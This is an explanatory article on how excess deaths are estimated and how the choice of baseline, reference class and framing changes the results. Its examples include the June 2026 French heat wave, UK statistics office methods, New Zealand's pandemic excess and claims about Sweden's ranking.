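# Excess Deaths, Base Rates and the Comparison of Rare Risks

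## What are excess deaths, base rates and reference classes?

Excess deaths, or excess mortality, are the deaths observed in a period minus the deaths expected had the event under study not happened. Epidemiologists use the measure to estimate the toll of heat waves, epidemics and other disasters whose victims nobody can count individually. Anyone who calls a disaster unusually deadly, or a rare danger small, is also comparing it with something, such as a normal year's deaths, earlier disasters or everyday accidents, and a different comparison can reverse the conclusion. A baseline is the number or rate of deaths expected in normal conditions. A base rate is the frequency of an outcome among a set of similar cases, which is called the reference class.

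### One heat wave, three comparisons

From 17 June to 2 July 2026, a heat wave covered almost all of mainland France. *Heat Waves and Health* (2026), a bulletin from the national public health agency, Santé publique France, reports that 21,674 people died in the affected areas on the affected days. The agency would have expected 15,910 deaths without the heat. The difference of 5,764 deaths is about 0.9% of the 651,000 deaths in France in all of 2025, a total reported in Thélot's *Demographic report 2025* (2026), the yearly summary from the statistics office Insee.

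Readers of the news will have seen this toll compared in three ways. One comparison is with normal mortality. Deaths were 36% above the expected level across the affected areas, and 81% above it in Île-de-France, the region around Paris.

Another comparison is with past disasters. Leicester (2026) notes in *France Saw 5,700 More Deaths Than Usual During Historic June Heat Wave* that a 2003 heat wave killed an estimated 15,000 people in France, so the June 2026 heat wave was a little more than a third as deadly. Le Quotidien du Médecin gives 10,420 heat-related deaths for 2022, but that figure covers the whole summer, including hot days outside any official heat wave, so comparing it with June 2026 alone makes June look mild. A closer match in scope for the 2022 figure is the 8,117 excess deaths that Picard (2026) reports in *Plus de 8 000 morts pendant les canicules* for all the French heat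 waves from May to August 2026, though this total leaves out the days between them.

The heat wave's toll can also be compared with deaths from other causes. Road accidents killed 3,263 people in mainland France in 2025, according to *L'accidentalité routière en France* (2026), the annual report of the road safety observatory, ONISR. The heat wave therefore killed more people in about two weeks than the roads did in a year. ONISR counts people who die at the scene or within thirty days of the accident, so each of the 3,263 is an identifiable case. The 5,764 heat wave deaths are instead the difference between the number of people who died and the agency's estimate of how many would have died anyway, so it cannot identify which deaths were the extra ones.

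### Observed minus expected

Excess deaths are the observed deaths *O* minus the baseline *B*, and the relative excess is (*O* − *B*) / *B*. For the French heat wave, the excess was 21,674 − 15,910 = 5,764 deaths, and the relative excess was 5,764 / 15,910 = 36.2%. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, compares each month's deaths with the average for that month in 2016–2019, and the percentage is negative when fewer people died than that average.

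Death certificates undercount heat deaths because doctors seldom record heat as the main cause, as Keating (2026) explains in *Q&A*, Carbon Brief's guide to heat-death statistics. Heat strains the heart and kidneys, and if someone's heart fails on a 40-degree day, the certificate will usually record a heart attack. Certificates can also miss influenza deaths. When influenza struck Paris in 1890, physicians certified 243 deaths as influenza. The statistician Jacques Bertillon compared deaths at the epidemic's peak with the level before it and estimated a toll of at least 5,000, according to *Increased Mortality Rates During the 2025 Chikungunya Epidemic in Réunion Island*.

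An estimate of excess deaths includes the effects of anything else that raised or lowered deaths in the same days, so attributing the excess to heat requires ruling out other causes. In ABC News' *Europe's early heat wave led to a spike in deaths* (2026), Lasse Vestergaard, whose institute in Denmark coordinates the European mortality-monitoring network EuroMOMO, attributed the continent's excess in late June to heat because he could see no other obvious explanation for one so large. That reasoning is convincing here, but it would be much weaker for a small excess in January, when influenza, cold and chance are all plausible explanations.

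The classic statement of the difficulty comes from William Farr (1807–83), who from 1842 to 1880 headed the Statistical Department of the General Register Office, the body that registered deaths in England and Wales. *COVID-19* (Heneghan and Jefferson, 2020) quotes him: "The death rate is a fact; anything beyond this is an inference." The 15,910 deaths that France would have had in a cooler June are an inference, because the agency had to model them from earlier years and nobody can check them against a register as they could recorded deaths. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski makes the same distinction in *Excess mortality or excessive assumptions?*, where he describes excess mortality as a scenario model, not data.

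The number of excess deaths depends on the baseline, as a publication from Farr's office shows. *The Public Health in 1857*, an unsigned extract from the Registrar-General's quarterly return, gives 420,019 deaths in England and Wales for that year, or 21.76 per 1,000 people. The average for the ten preceding years was 22.76. By that baseline 1857 was a good year, with some 19,000 fewer deaths than the earlier rate would have given. The extract then questions whether the average is the right standard, and turns to sixty-four districts, mostly farming country, where no more than 17 people in 1,000 died each year. At that rate about 328,000 people would have died in 1857, so the excess was 91,856. The extract insists that those deaths were as unnatural as if the victims had been shot or drowned.

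Both calculations use the same register, and both are correct. Comparing England's deaths with the ten-year average shows whether 1857 was a bad year, while comparing them with the healthy districts shows how many people bad drains and foul air might be killing every year, even in good years. Either result can be called "excess" deaths, so an excess figure means little unless the reader knows which baseline was subtracted.

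Farr's "fact" can also take time to establish. The Straits Times' *Europe recorded 10,000 excess deaths during late-June heatwave, data show* (2026) gave EuroMOMO's first estimate for the week of 22 to 28 June 2026 as 10,650 excess deaths. Four days later, ABC News reported 14,260 for the same week. In France, town halls send in deaths with a delay, and the data come from about 5,000 municipalities that account for 84% of the country's deaths, according to Santé publique France's *5,764 excess deaths in France during the heat wave* (2026). The agency extrapolates the rest. The 21,674 "observed" deaths were therefore still partly an estimate three weeks after the heat wave, and the agency presented its toll as preliminary.

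### How many people die in an ordinary year

About 63.1 million people die worldwide each year, or 173,000 a day, according to UN projections republished by IndexMundi's *World Deaths Clock*. That is 0.77% of a population that Our World in Data (2023) puts at around 8.2 billion, or one person in 130. Statistics Times gives a matching rate of 7.67 deaths per 1,000 people for 2025. These numbers come from the 2024 edition of the UN's *World Population Prospects*, which is still the current edition.

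Death rates vary widely between countries. China has the most deaths of any country, 11.72 million a year according to Statistics Times (2025), which is a little over 8 per 1,000 of its roughly 1.4 billion inhabitants. France has 651,000 deaths a year among 69.1 million people, or 9.4 per 1,000. The Holy See has the fewest deaths, 13 a year, but the highest death rate, 25.08 per 1,000.

Crude death rates make no allowance for age. Many of the Vatican's few hundred residents are elderly clergy, so its high crude rate does not show that it is a dangerous place to live. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) notes that of two countries with similar mortality at every age, the one with the older population will have the higher crude rate. A percentage change also means little when the numbers are small. Five more deaths than usual in the Vatican would be a rise of 38%, a larger relative excess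 than the French heat wave produced, but could easily be due to chance.

### Base rates, windows and framing

These national figures are base rates. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a class of cases, used as a starting estimate for a new case. If we knew only that a person lives in France, we would estimate their chance of dying within a year at about 0.94%.

The reference class is the set of past cases one groups the new case with to get that number. Usually several are available. A forty-year-old gardener who lives in the Vatican belongs to the human race, of whom 0.77% die each year, to the residents of the Holy See, of whom 2.5% do, and to forty-year-olds, who have a far lower death rate than either. All three base rates are accurate, but only the last is much use for pricing the gardener's life insurance.

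An observation window is the period over which one counts or averages deaths. Santé publique France (2026) estimates that heat caused 3 in every 100 deaths in France over the whole summer of 2025 and 12 in every 100 during that summer's heat waves. The choice of window can even change whether deaths are above or below average. Deaths in England were below average for 1857 as a whole, but in the last quarter they exceeded the average for the same quarter of the previous ten years by 11,646.

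Framing means presenting the same risk in different words, units or number formats. For example, one newspaper might write that the heat raised deaths by more than a third, and another that it accounted for less than 1% of a year's deaths. A calculation for France shows how much the numbers can differ between formats. INED (2026), the French demographic institute, puts the population of mainland France at 66.8 million. Life expectancy in France is 85.9 years for women and 80.3 for men, so 83 years is a reasonable approximation of a lifetime.

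| Format | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 21,674 − 15,910 | 5,764 deaths |
| Rate | 5,764 ÷ 66.8 million people | 86 per million, or 1 person in 11,600 |
| Share of deaths on the affected days | 5,764 ÷ 21,674 | 27% |
| Share of a year's deaths | 5,764 ÷ 651,000 | 0.9% |
| Lifetime chance, with such a heat wave every summer | 1 − (1 − 0.000086)^83 | 0.7%, or 1 in 140 |
| Lifetime chance, with one every 23 years | 0.000086 × 83 ÷ 23 | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,200 |

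The calculations are rough. For instance, the 651,000 deaths include France's overseas departments, which the heat wave figure leaves out. The lifetime rows need much stronger assumptions than the others. They assume that everyone faces the same risk, though people aged 75 and over made up about two thirds of the dead. They also depend on a guess about how often such a heat wave will come. The 23-year interval is just the gap between 2003 and 2026, and it is probably too long in a warming climate. Assuming a heat wave every summer instead of every 23 years changes the lifetime risk by a factor of 23, and facts about June 2026 can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

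### Two opposite errors

Comparisons like these can go wrong in either direction. One error is to mistake a normal fluctuation for a catastrophe. Deaths always differ somewhat from the baseline, and in most weeks the French agency reports only ordinary variation. For the week before Christmas 2025, for example, Santé publique France (2025) reported that deaths stayed "within the usual range of fluctuation". In the eight weeks before the June heat wave, the countries in the EuroMOMO network together recorded about 500 fewer deaths a week than usual. If they had recorded 500 more a week instead, a headline about 4,000 extra deaths in two months would have been accurate, but the increase would have been less than 1%, because about 70,000 people die in those countries in a normal summer week.

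Trends can mislead in the same way. According to INED, yearly deaths in France rose by 57,000 between 2015 and 2025, an average increase of 5,700 a year, which is almost exactly the toll of the heat wave. In 2025 alone, deaths rose by 1.5%, or nearly 10,000. A deadly influenza season explains part of that increase, but life expectancy still rose that year. Because its population is growing and ageing, France could have 5,700 more deaths than the year before in an ordinary year. The heat wave's 5,764 deaths, however, were in addition to the number the agency expected from trend and season, and more than half of them occurred within three days.

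The opposite error is to call a real danger negligible because of a misleading average or a bad comparison. The 5,764 deaths average 250 a year over the 23 years since 2003, a thirteenth of annual road deaths, but no actual year in France was like that. At its peak the heat was killing more than 1,000 people a day in a country where about 1,800 die on an average day, and hospitals and undertakers had to cope with that load all at once. An average over so few events is also a poor guide to the next one, especially for dangers such as pandemics, where a handful of extreme cases can make up most of the total.

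Widening the population makes a danger look smaller just as effectively. About 7,200 people die worldwide every hour, so the excess deaths from the whole French heat wave equal 48 minutes of world deaths. By that standard, hardly anything that happens to a single country would count. The toll also grows when more places are included. In *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe*, Barnes, Masselot and colleagues estimate 50,391 heat-related deaths in 854 European cities from June to August 2026. They used a different method, calculating deaths from the known relation between temperature and mortality in each city, so their estimate should not be ranked against the French excess. Among the 173 million people who live in those cities, that is still fewer than 3 deaths per 10,000.

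## How is the number of expected deaths estimated?

To estimate expected deaths, statisticians choose a reference period of past years that represent normal conditions and a rule for projecting mortality from those years to the period being studied. Every such rule involves an assumption about how mortality changes. Even using a plain average means assuming that the expected number of deaths stays constant from year to year, as De Nicola and Kauermann (2023) point out in *Estimating excess mortality in high-income countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*.

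### Last year's deaths, an average and a trend

Suppose a country had 100,000, 102,000, 104,000, 106,000 and 108,000 deaths in five successive years, and then 112,000 in the sixth. Three simple baselines give different estimates of the expected deaths in the sixth year.

| Baseline | Expected deaths | Excess | Relative excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's deaths | 108,000 | 4,000 | 3.7% |
| Five-year average | 104,000 | 8,000 | 7.7% |
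| Linear trend | 110,000 | 2,000 | 1.8% |

The previous year's deaths are the easiest baseline to find, but any single year may be unusual. In 2019, for example, much of Europe had a mild influenza season and low mortality, so comparing 2020 with 2019 alone makes the pandemic look somewhat worse than comparing it with a typical year would. *Quantifying and communicating the burden of COVID-19* deliberately uses a single year, comparing German deaths in 2020 with those in 2016 because influenza activity was similarly low in both.

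Averaging the previous five years smooths out good and bad influenza seasons, but the average lags behind any trend because the middle of that period is three years before the year in question. If deaths grow by 2,000 a year, the average is 6,000 too low, and ordinary growth accounts for three quarters of the 8,000 excess deaths in the example.

This happened in the United Kingdom, where the Office for National Statistics (ONS) took its expected deaths from a five-year average until February 2024. That method gave 6,006 excess deaths for 2019, although the UK's age-adjusted death rate fell by 3.9% that year. *Excess Deaths Information Paper* (2025), from Northern Ireland's statistics agency, NISRA, describes the same contradiction there, where deaths fell to 15,758 in 2019 but still exceeded the five-year average of 15,523. From 2011 to 2019, the UK's yearly figures add up to about 120,000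 excess deaths under the old average, against about 26,000 under the regression model that replaced it. Good and bad years should roughly cancel out over nine years without a pandemic, so the old baseline was probably too low.

A linear trend removes the lag. The statistician draws the straight line that best fits deaths in the past five years and extends it by one year. In the example, the line rises by 2,000 a year and reaches 110,000, which leaves an excess of only 2,000.

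A trend's weakness is that it is sensitive to the last few observations. Suppose a severe influenza season had raised deaths in the fifth year from 108,000 to 113,000. The average would rise by 1,000, to 105,000. The slope of the line would steepen from 2,000 to 3,000 a year, and the forecast for the sixth year would rise to 114,000. The same 112,000 deaths would then count as a shortfall of 2,000. With five years of data, the forecast shifts by 80% of any shock in the final year. This is a particular problem after a crisis, when deaths often dip because some frail people have died earlier than they otherwise would have. A trend fitted through the crisis raises the forecast just when this dip, called mortality displacement, lowers the number of deaths.

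### Population growth and ageing

Population growth and ageing push deaths up in other countries as well as France. The UK's population grew by about 12% between 2006 and 2023, according to the ONS, and the number of people aged 70 or over grew by 35%. In Germany, the number of people aged 80 and over rose by about a quarter in the five years before the pandemic. De Nicola and Kauermann cite an official estimate that ageing alone adds about 2% to German deaths each year.

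Deaths can rise as a population ages, even if the death rate in each age group stays the same. A town of one million people might have 900,000 people under 70, who die at a rate of 3 per 1,000 a year, and 100,000 aged 70 or over, who die at a rate of 60 per 1,000. It would have 2,700 + 6,000 = 8,700 deaths a year. If 120,000 of the million were 70 or over a few years later, and both rates were unchanged, it would have 2,640 + 7,200 = 9,840 deaths a year, a rise of 13%.

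An age-standardised rate removes this effect. It is the death rate a population would have if its age structure matched a fixed standard. To calculate it, a statistician multiplies each age group's death rate by that group's share of the standard population and adds up the results. With the town's original age structure as the standard, the rate is 8.7 per 1,000 in both years. For the UK, ONS uses the 2013 European Standard Population.

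Standardised rates are good for comparing years or countries, but a count of excess deaths needs the actual population. De Nicola and Kauermann go directly from age-specific risks to expected deaths. They start from life tables, which give the probability *q* that someone of a given age dies before their next birthday, and calculate

*expected deaths* = Σ *q̃*(*x*) × *P*(*x*),

where *P*(*x*) is the number of people aged *x* at the start of the year and *q̃*(*x*) is the average of the probabilities for ages *x* and *x* + 1. The averaging is necessary because most people have a birthday partway through the year, and so spend some of it at the higher age. The calculation involves no trend, so one mild influenza season cannot tilt a forecast. The cost is that the method ignores real improvements in health since the reference period.

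Coarse age groups can account for only part of the effect of an ageing population. As a country ages, for instance, its 15 to 64 group includes more people near 64, whose risk of death is far higher than a teenager's. De Nicola and Kauermann found that their estimates, which use single years of age, differed by around 5% in some countries from those of a study with five broad age groups, although the two studies also used different reference periods.

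All these adjustments need population figures, which are published late. ONS had no official estimate of the mid-2022 population of England and Wales until November 2023. It uses projections until official estimates are available, and revises its past estimates of excess deaths when it gets better population figures. An estimate of excess deaths can therefore change years later even if the number of registered deaths stays the same.

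### Serfling's seasonal curve

In countries with cold winters, deaths rise in winter and fall in summer, so a yearly baseline is no use for judging the number of deaths in a single week in January. In 1963 Robert Serfling, of the US public health agency CDC, published a solution to the related problem of estimating how many people influenza killed, which death certificates do not show reliably.

Serfling's method, which *Impact of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza on Emergency Department Visits* summarises, starts with the weeks when influenza was not circulating. The statistician fits a smooth wave to the deaths in those weeks and extends it through the influenza season. The extended wave estimates the deaths expected in a winter without influenza, though such winters are very rare. The statistician attributes the deaths above the wave to influenza.

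The result depends on which weeks count as free of influenza. *Determinants of Influenza Mortality Trends*, a study of the United States from 1959 to 2016, found the best fit using June to September. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) instead uses spring and autumn weeks in its version of the method for EuroMOMO, as Crofts, Caul and colleagues (2023) explain in *Calculating the excess mortality baseline*, a paper for the UK's statistical review panel. Using those weeks keeps both winter influenza and summer heat waves out of the baseline.

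Serfling's approach needs only death counts and population figures, so historians of disease can apply it to periods with no laboratory tests. But it can count deaths from other causes as influenza deaths if those causes follow the same seasons, and it sometimes produces a negative number of influenza deaths. It is also poorly suited to the tropics. *Influenza Pandemics in Singapore, a Tropical, Globally Connected City* replaces the seasonal wave with a regression line through the two years before and after each pandemic year, because influenza in Singapore has no well-defined season.

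### A Poisson model, term by term

Most current methods put trend, season and population into one equation. A clear example comes from Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), who in *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024* estimated expected deaths for 34 countries in order to look for a dip in mortality after the pandemic. Their model of the expected deaths *μ* in week *t* has this form:

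log *μ*(*t*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ sin(2π*t*/52) + *β*₂ cos(2π*t*/52) + *β*₃ sin(4π*t*/52) + *β*₄ cos(4π*t*/52) + *β*₅ × *year* + log *E*(*t*)

Because the left side is a logarithm, the terms on the right multiply expected deaths instead of adding to them. This lets the model reflect that a 10% rise in mortality from cold weather adds more deaths in a large country than in a small one.

The constant *β*₀ sets the general level of the death rate. The first sine and cosine form a wave that repeats once a year. Together they can put the peak in any week, whereas a sine alone would fix its date in advance. If that wave swings between +0.1 and −0.1, expected deaths are about 10.5% above the middle level at the peak and 9.5% below it at the trough. The second pair repeats twice a year and corrects the shape, for instance where the winter peak is sharper than the summer trough.

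The yearly term *β*₅ is the trend, which compounds from year to year. Chen and colleagues estimated it at −0.0212 for Australia, so mortality fell by about 2.1% a year. It was +0.0096 for Portugal, a rise of about 1% a year. Before the pandemic, 13 of the 34 countries had a clear downward trend, 8 had a clear upward one, and the rest had no clear trend.

*E*(*t*) is the population at risk, measured in person-weeks. Its logarithm enters the equation as an offset, a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1 instead of being estimated, so doubling the population doubles the expected deaths. The equation therefore in effect models the death rate, even though its output is a number of deaths.

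Age is absent from the equation because Chen and colleagues fitted it separately for men and women in each of five age groups, then added up the results. They used weekly deaths from 2015 to 2019 and extended the fitted curves to the end of 2024, which is a long way to extend a five-year trend. Australia's expected death rate falls by 2.1% a year, so it is 10% lower in 2024 than in 2019. If the improvement would have slowed anyway, the expected death rate is too low, and some of the "excess" comes from that error.

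The Poisson distribution describes how counts vary when deaths occur independently. Its variance equals its mean, so a week with 10,000 expected deaths would have a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100, or 1%. Real deaths vary more than that, because a cold spell or an influenza outbreak affects many people at once. An overdispersed model allows for this extra variation, which would otherwise make ordinary weeks look alarming.

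In February 2024, the ONS adopted a model of the same type. It also has a trend and a population offset, but it estimates a separate effect for each week of the year instead of fitting a seasonal wave, and it includes age, sex and English region. The UK's baseline therefore includes deaths from a typical winter's influenza, whereas Serfling's excludes them. If influenza killed 10,000 people in a typical winter, all of those deaths could count as excess under Serfling's method and almost none under the UK's.

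Crofts and colleagues had proposed a test for any new method. Since influenza was severe in 2015 and mild in 2019, a good baseline should show an excess in 2015 and a deficit in 2019. The new UK model shows an excess of 30,858 deaths in 2015 and a deficit of 34,408 in 2019. The old average also showed an excess in 2015, but it did not show a deficit in 2019.

Public holidays can distort estimates of excess deaths even when the model of mortality is good, because ONS counts deaths by date of registration and register offices close on those days. Over Easter 2011, UK excess deaths appeared to fall sharply for two weeks and then rise sharply for two more as the offices caught up. In *Options for refining the excess mortality methodology* (2024), a discussion paper for the same review panel, ONS describes these swings as artefacts and proposes to correct for them.

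### What a prediction interval adds

A single expected number does not show how far deaths in a normal year might differ from it. Statisticians use two kinds of interval for this, and they are easy to confuse. A confidence interval covers uncertainty about the average, because a line fitted to only a few past years could be a little too high or too low. A prediction interval also covers random variation in the year being predicted, so it is always wider.

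In the worked example, the five past years lie exactly on a line, which real data never do. Suppose that yearly deaths usually scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 900. The 95% confidence interval for the sixth year is then

110,000 ± 1.96 × 900 × √(1/5 + 9/10), or about 108,150 to 111,850.

The 1/5 reflects uncertainty about the level of the line, and the 9/10 reflects uncertainty about its slope, which grows with distance from the middle of the data. The prediction interval adds 1 under the square root for the sixth year's own variation:

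110,000 ± 1.96 × 900 × √(1 + 1/5 + 9/10), or about 107,450 to 112,550.

The 112,000 observed deaths fall outside the first interval and inside the second. They are above the best estimate of the average, but that many deaths could easily occur in a normal year.

Small deviations can still matter if they persist, because a steady excess accumulates over many weeks while random variation tends to cancel out. In Australia, weekly deaths were within the 95% interval for almost all of January to August 2024, according to the Actuaries Institute's *Mortality in first eight months of 2024*. But deaths were above the prediction in most weeks from June to August, and the total for the eight months was significantly high.

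Neither interval accounts for a poor choice of reference period. ONS estimated 10,994 excess deaths in the UK in 2023, with a 95% confidence interval from 8,719 to 13,269. In its options paper, ONS repeats the calculation with reference periods of different lengths. Three years of data give a deficit of 17,932 deaths, and six years give an excess of 15,417. The choice of period, which ONS calls "essentially arbitrary", moves the estimate by more than 33,000 deaths, while the published interval is about 4,500 deaths wide. ONS therefore suggests wider "uncertainty intervals" that would also reflect a range of reference periods.

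De Nicola and Kauermann recalculate expected deaths five times without a probability model, using the mortality of each reference year in turn, and report the lowest and highest results as a plausible range. For Germany in 2020 and 2021 the excess was 0.2%, with a range from −3.2% to +3.5%. The range has no stated probability, but it is easy to understand. It means that German mortality in those two years was between the levels of the best and worst years from 2015 to 2019.

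### Do pandemic years belong in the reference period?

Before 2020, statisticians could simply use the latest five years to estimate expected deaths. Since then they have had to decide what counts as normal. Crofts and colleagues distinguish between the deaths there would have been without a pandemic and the deaths to expect given that one has happened. Pre-pandemic years suit the first estimate and are the right choice for measuring the toll of COVID-19, but they become less suitable each year because nobody knows how mortality would have developed by 2026 without the virus. Recent years make more sense for spotting a new threat, but they contain exceptional peaks in deaths.

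As a compromise, the UK's ONS uses a moving five-year reference period but drops any month in which COVID-19 was the underlying cause of at least 15% of deaths. This removes April and May 2020 and November 2020 to February 2021, but keeps the rest of the pandemic. The period ends a year before the month being studied, so that a new outbreak does not immediately raise the expected number of deaths. The reference period for December 2026 therefore runs from January 2021 to December 2025, and no longer includes any month from before the pandemic.

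The choice of baseline years has a large effect on the estimate. *Excess mortality within England* (2024), from England's Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), gives 26,976 excess deaths for 2023 using the trend from 2015 to 2019, and 10,890 using the trend from 2018 to 2022. Death rates were falling before the pandemic, but the later trend is almost flat, so it gives more expected deaths and therefore fewer excess deaths. New population estimates also account for some of the difference.

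Some distortion remains even after the worst months are dropped. Mortality was low in 2019 and higher from 2020 to 2022, so a line through those years slopes upwards. The model's estimate of expected deaths in England and Wales from the start of 2024 to 20 September was 444,865, slightly more than the 444,099 that registrars had recorded in the same weeks of 2020. This produced an apparent deficit of 32,114 deaths. ONS partly defends the result in the options paper, since the age-standardised rate in 2024 was low and 2019, with a similar rate, had a comparable deficit. But it is hard to accept an expected toll above that of the first pandemic year as normal.

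One remedy in the paper is to carry forward the level that the fitted line reaches at the end of the reference period, instead of extending the trend. If death rates rose by 1% every year, a projected trend would soon show no excess, because the expected deaths would already include the rise. The carried-forward level would show an excess of about 1% each year. This makes it better at revealing a slow decline in health, but it measures change since last year rather than deaths beyond those expected.

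Another option was a longer reference period, which would dilute the pandemic years. The paper advises against it for now, because the swing in mortality between 2019 and 2022 would stay in the data longer. Nafilyan (2025), the deputy director of ONS's health division, reports in *Excess deaths* that ONS dropped the idea because of the review panel's response. ONS instead proposed to adjust for public holidays, use finer age groups and account more fully for uncertainty.

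UKHSA's *Weekly all-cause mortality surveillance* (2026) excludes all data from March 2020 to March 2022 when estimating expected deaths. Australian actuaries instead included COVID-19 in expected mortality. For 2024, they started from the previous year's death rates, allowed for a year's improvement in health, and assumed two COVID-19 waves a year, each with 20% fewer deaths than the one before, according to Actuaries Digital's *Excess Mortality in First Two Months of 2024 Was Nil* (2024). An excess of zero on that baseline means that deaths from all causes, including COVID-19, matched the actuaries' forecast, though mortality could still have been above its level before the pandemic.

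The most direct way to find out whether the choice of baseline matters is to try several on the same event. *Increased Mortality Rates During the 2025 Chikungunya Epidemic in Réunion Island* does this for a large outbreak of a mosquito-borne virus on a French island of about 900,000 people. An official committee had attributed 27 deaths to the virus by the end of June 2025. The study compares death rates among people aged 65 and over with the average rates for the same calendar months between September 2022 and May 2024. It also fits two Poisson regressions to data going back to 2010, leaving out 2020 to 2022. One models seasonal variation with four pairs of Serfling-type sine and cosine terms, and the other estimates a separate effect for each calendar month.

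| Baseline | Expected deaths, March–May 2025 | Excess, March–May 2025 | Observed minus expected, September 2024–February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent months, 2022–2024 | 1,034 | 208 | −111 |
| Long-term regression with waves | 1,040 | 202 | −8 |
| Long-term regression with month effects | 1,044 | 198 | −10 |

The three estimates for the epidemic differ by only ten deaths, so the conclusion that it killed far more people than the official count is well supported. In April, deaths among older people were about a third above every baseline, and no reasonable choice of reference period could remove such a peak.

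The last column adds up the study's monthly figures and shows a disagreement between the methods that isn't visible in the headline results. In the six months before the peak, deaths were close to the number expected from the long-term regressions but well below the recent baseline. The largest gap was in December, when the recent baseline gave 408 expected deaths and both regressions gave 365. The recent figure was based on only two Decembers, and one or both may have been unusually deadly. Over all nine months, the excess would be 97 deaths with the recent baseline and 194 with the wave model. The regressions matched the quiet months much better, which is a good reason to prefer them here.

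## How much does the choice of baseline change the answer?

Changing the baseline would not erase an excess as large as Réunion's, but it could erase one of a few per cent. New Zealand's excess during the COVID-19 pandemic was that small, and it can be several thousand deaths or none, depending on which reasonable baseline is chosen.

### New Zealand: seven reference periods and a census

Plank, Senanayake and Lyon (2025), in *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand*, estimated excess deaths for 2020 to 2023 with a Poisson-type regression that allows for age, sex, season and trend. They reran the regression with reference periods of four to ten years, all ending in 2019. As a check, they fitted a straight line to the yearly standardised death rates. The observed deaths are the same in every row.

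| Reference period | Excess deaths, regression | 95% interval | Excess deaths, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | −316 | −3,472 to 2,349 | −9 |
| 2015–2019 | 2,118 | −303 to 4,369 | 2,325 |
| 2014–2019 (main estimate) | 2,849 | 705 to 4,712 | 3,005 |
| 2013–2019 | 1,168 | −711 to 2,889 | 1,031 |
| 2012–2019 | 2,532 | 894 to 4,018 | 2,661 |
| 2011–2019 | 4,073 | 2,603 to 5,423 | 4,375 |
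| 2010–2019 | 3,298 | 1,925 to 4,527 | 3,430 |

The two methods never differ by much more than 300 deaths, while the choice of baseline years changes the excess by over 4,000. The excess doesn't rise or fall steadily as the baseline gets longer. Adding 2015 raises it by about 2,400 deaths, and adding 2013 lowers it by about 1,700. Moving the start of the baseline from 2013 to 2012 changes the finding from no clear excess to a clear one.

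The excess estimate changes because each year added to the baseline changes the slope of the trend. If mortality in the added year was high, the decline since then looks steeper, so the model predicts fewer deaths in 2020–2023 and the estimated excess is larger. Adding a year with low mortality has the opposite effect.

A single unusual year affects the baseline more when the reference period is short. Suppose deaths in 2019 happened to be 1% below the underlying trend. A straight line fitted to 2016–2019 and extended over the next four years would put expected deaths about 1.45% too low on average. A line fitted to 2010–2019 would put them only about 0.5% too low. This is why the interval in the first row of the table is more than twice as wide as the one in the last. But fitting a line to the longer period assumes that mortality fell at the same pace for ten years, and the interval doesn't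 account for the risk that it didn't.

The main estimate had also changed, independently of the reference period, when Statistics New Zealand revised its population estimates using the 2023 census. Plank and colleagues had first published an excess of 1,040 deaths, or 0.7%, with an interval that included zero. With the same deaths and code but the revised population estimates, the excess rose to 2,849, or 2.0%, and the interval no longer included zero.

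The country had 44,500 fewer people in mid-2023 than the agency had estimated, a difference of 0.9%. The people removed from the estimate were mostly old, and the largest percentage cut was among those over 90. If one in five people over 90 dies each year, removing 1,000 of them from the estimate lowers expected deaths by 200 a year, while removing 1,000 thirty-year-olds lowers them by about one. The revision affected population estimates from 2018 onward and grew each year, so it hardly changed the death rates that the model estimated from the reference period, but it reduced the population to which the model applied those rates. Expected deaths fell by about 1,800, or 1.3%, and the excess rose by the same number.

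Even the highest figure in the table is only about 3% of expected deaths, whereas Plank and colleagues note that many comparable countries had an excess close to 10%. New Zealand's excess was therefore low by international standards for every reference period they tried. Whether it had any excess at all is much less certain, and depends on the end date as well as the reference period. For 2020 to 2022, without the last year, the main estimate is 899 excess deaths, and only two of the seven reference periods give an interval that excludes zero.

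### Did Sweden have the lowest excess deaths in the world?

In November 2025, Jay Bhattacharya and Matthew Memoli, the two most senior officials of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), published an essay in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. They argue that governments should stop collecting and studying unknown viruses in preparation for the next pandemic, because the work is dangerous and cannot predict which virus will come. They would rather improve people's general health. Their main example is Sweden. Without a lockdown or school closures, they write, it was "the best in the world at protecting human life", with the lowest age-adjusted excess deaths from all causes between March 2020 and December 2024. They partly credit Swedes' good metabolic health.

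Age-adjusted deaths from all causes over almost five years are a sensible measure. They don't depend on virus testing, death certificates or the number of old people in a country, and the long window includes slow harms, such as those of missed medical care, that a count for 2020 alone would leave out.

Kucharski points out that the graph linked in the essay uses average mortality in 2017–2019 as the expected level for every later year. Swedish mortality was a good deal lower in 2018, and especially in 2019, than in 2017, so the average is well above the level just before the pandemic. On this baseline, Sweden's excess for the whole period is negative, which would mean that more Swedes would have died without the pandemic. New Zealand's excess is also negative, but its measures against COVID-19 also suppressed other seasonal infections in 2020 and 2021. A similar reduction in deaths is hard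 to believe for Sweden, which the virus hit hard in 2020.

Because an average lags behind a trend, this baseline favours any country where mortality was already falling. The middle of 2020–2024 is four years after the middle of 2017–2019. If a country's death rate falls by 2% a year and the pandemic has no effect on it, the rate in the later period will be about 8% below the earlier average. A country with level mortality and no pandemic deaths would score zero. Rankings by this method therefore partly reflect how fast mortality was falling before 2020.

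Kucharski replaced the average with linear trends, applying the same rule to each country.

| Baseline | Result for 2020–2024 |
|---|---|
| Average of 2017–2019 | Sweden has a negative excess, below New Zealand's |
| Trend through 2017–2019 | Sweden has a positive and much higher excess |
| Trend through 2018–2019 | Sweden does worse than the United States |
| Trend through 2013–2015 | New Zealand does worst of the three, and the United States best |

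The last two rows are there as a warning. Kucharski calls the choice of 2013–2015 totally arbitrary, and a trend through two years is hardly better. If Swedish mortality in 2019 was 1% lower than usual by chance, a line through 2018 and 2019 would put average expected deaths for 2020–2024 about 4% too low. But the trend through 2017–2019 uses the same years as the graph behind the essay, and that trend alone turns Sweden's excess from negative to positive.

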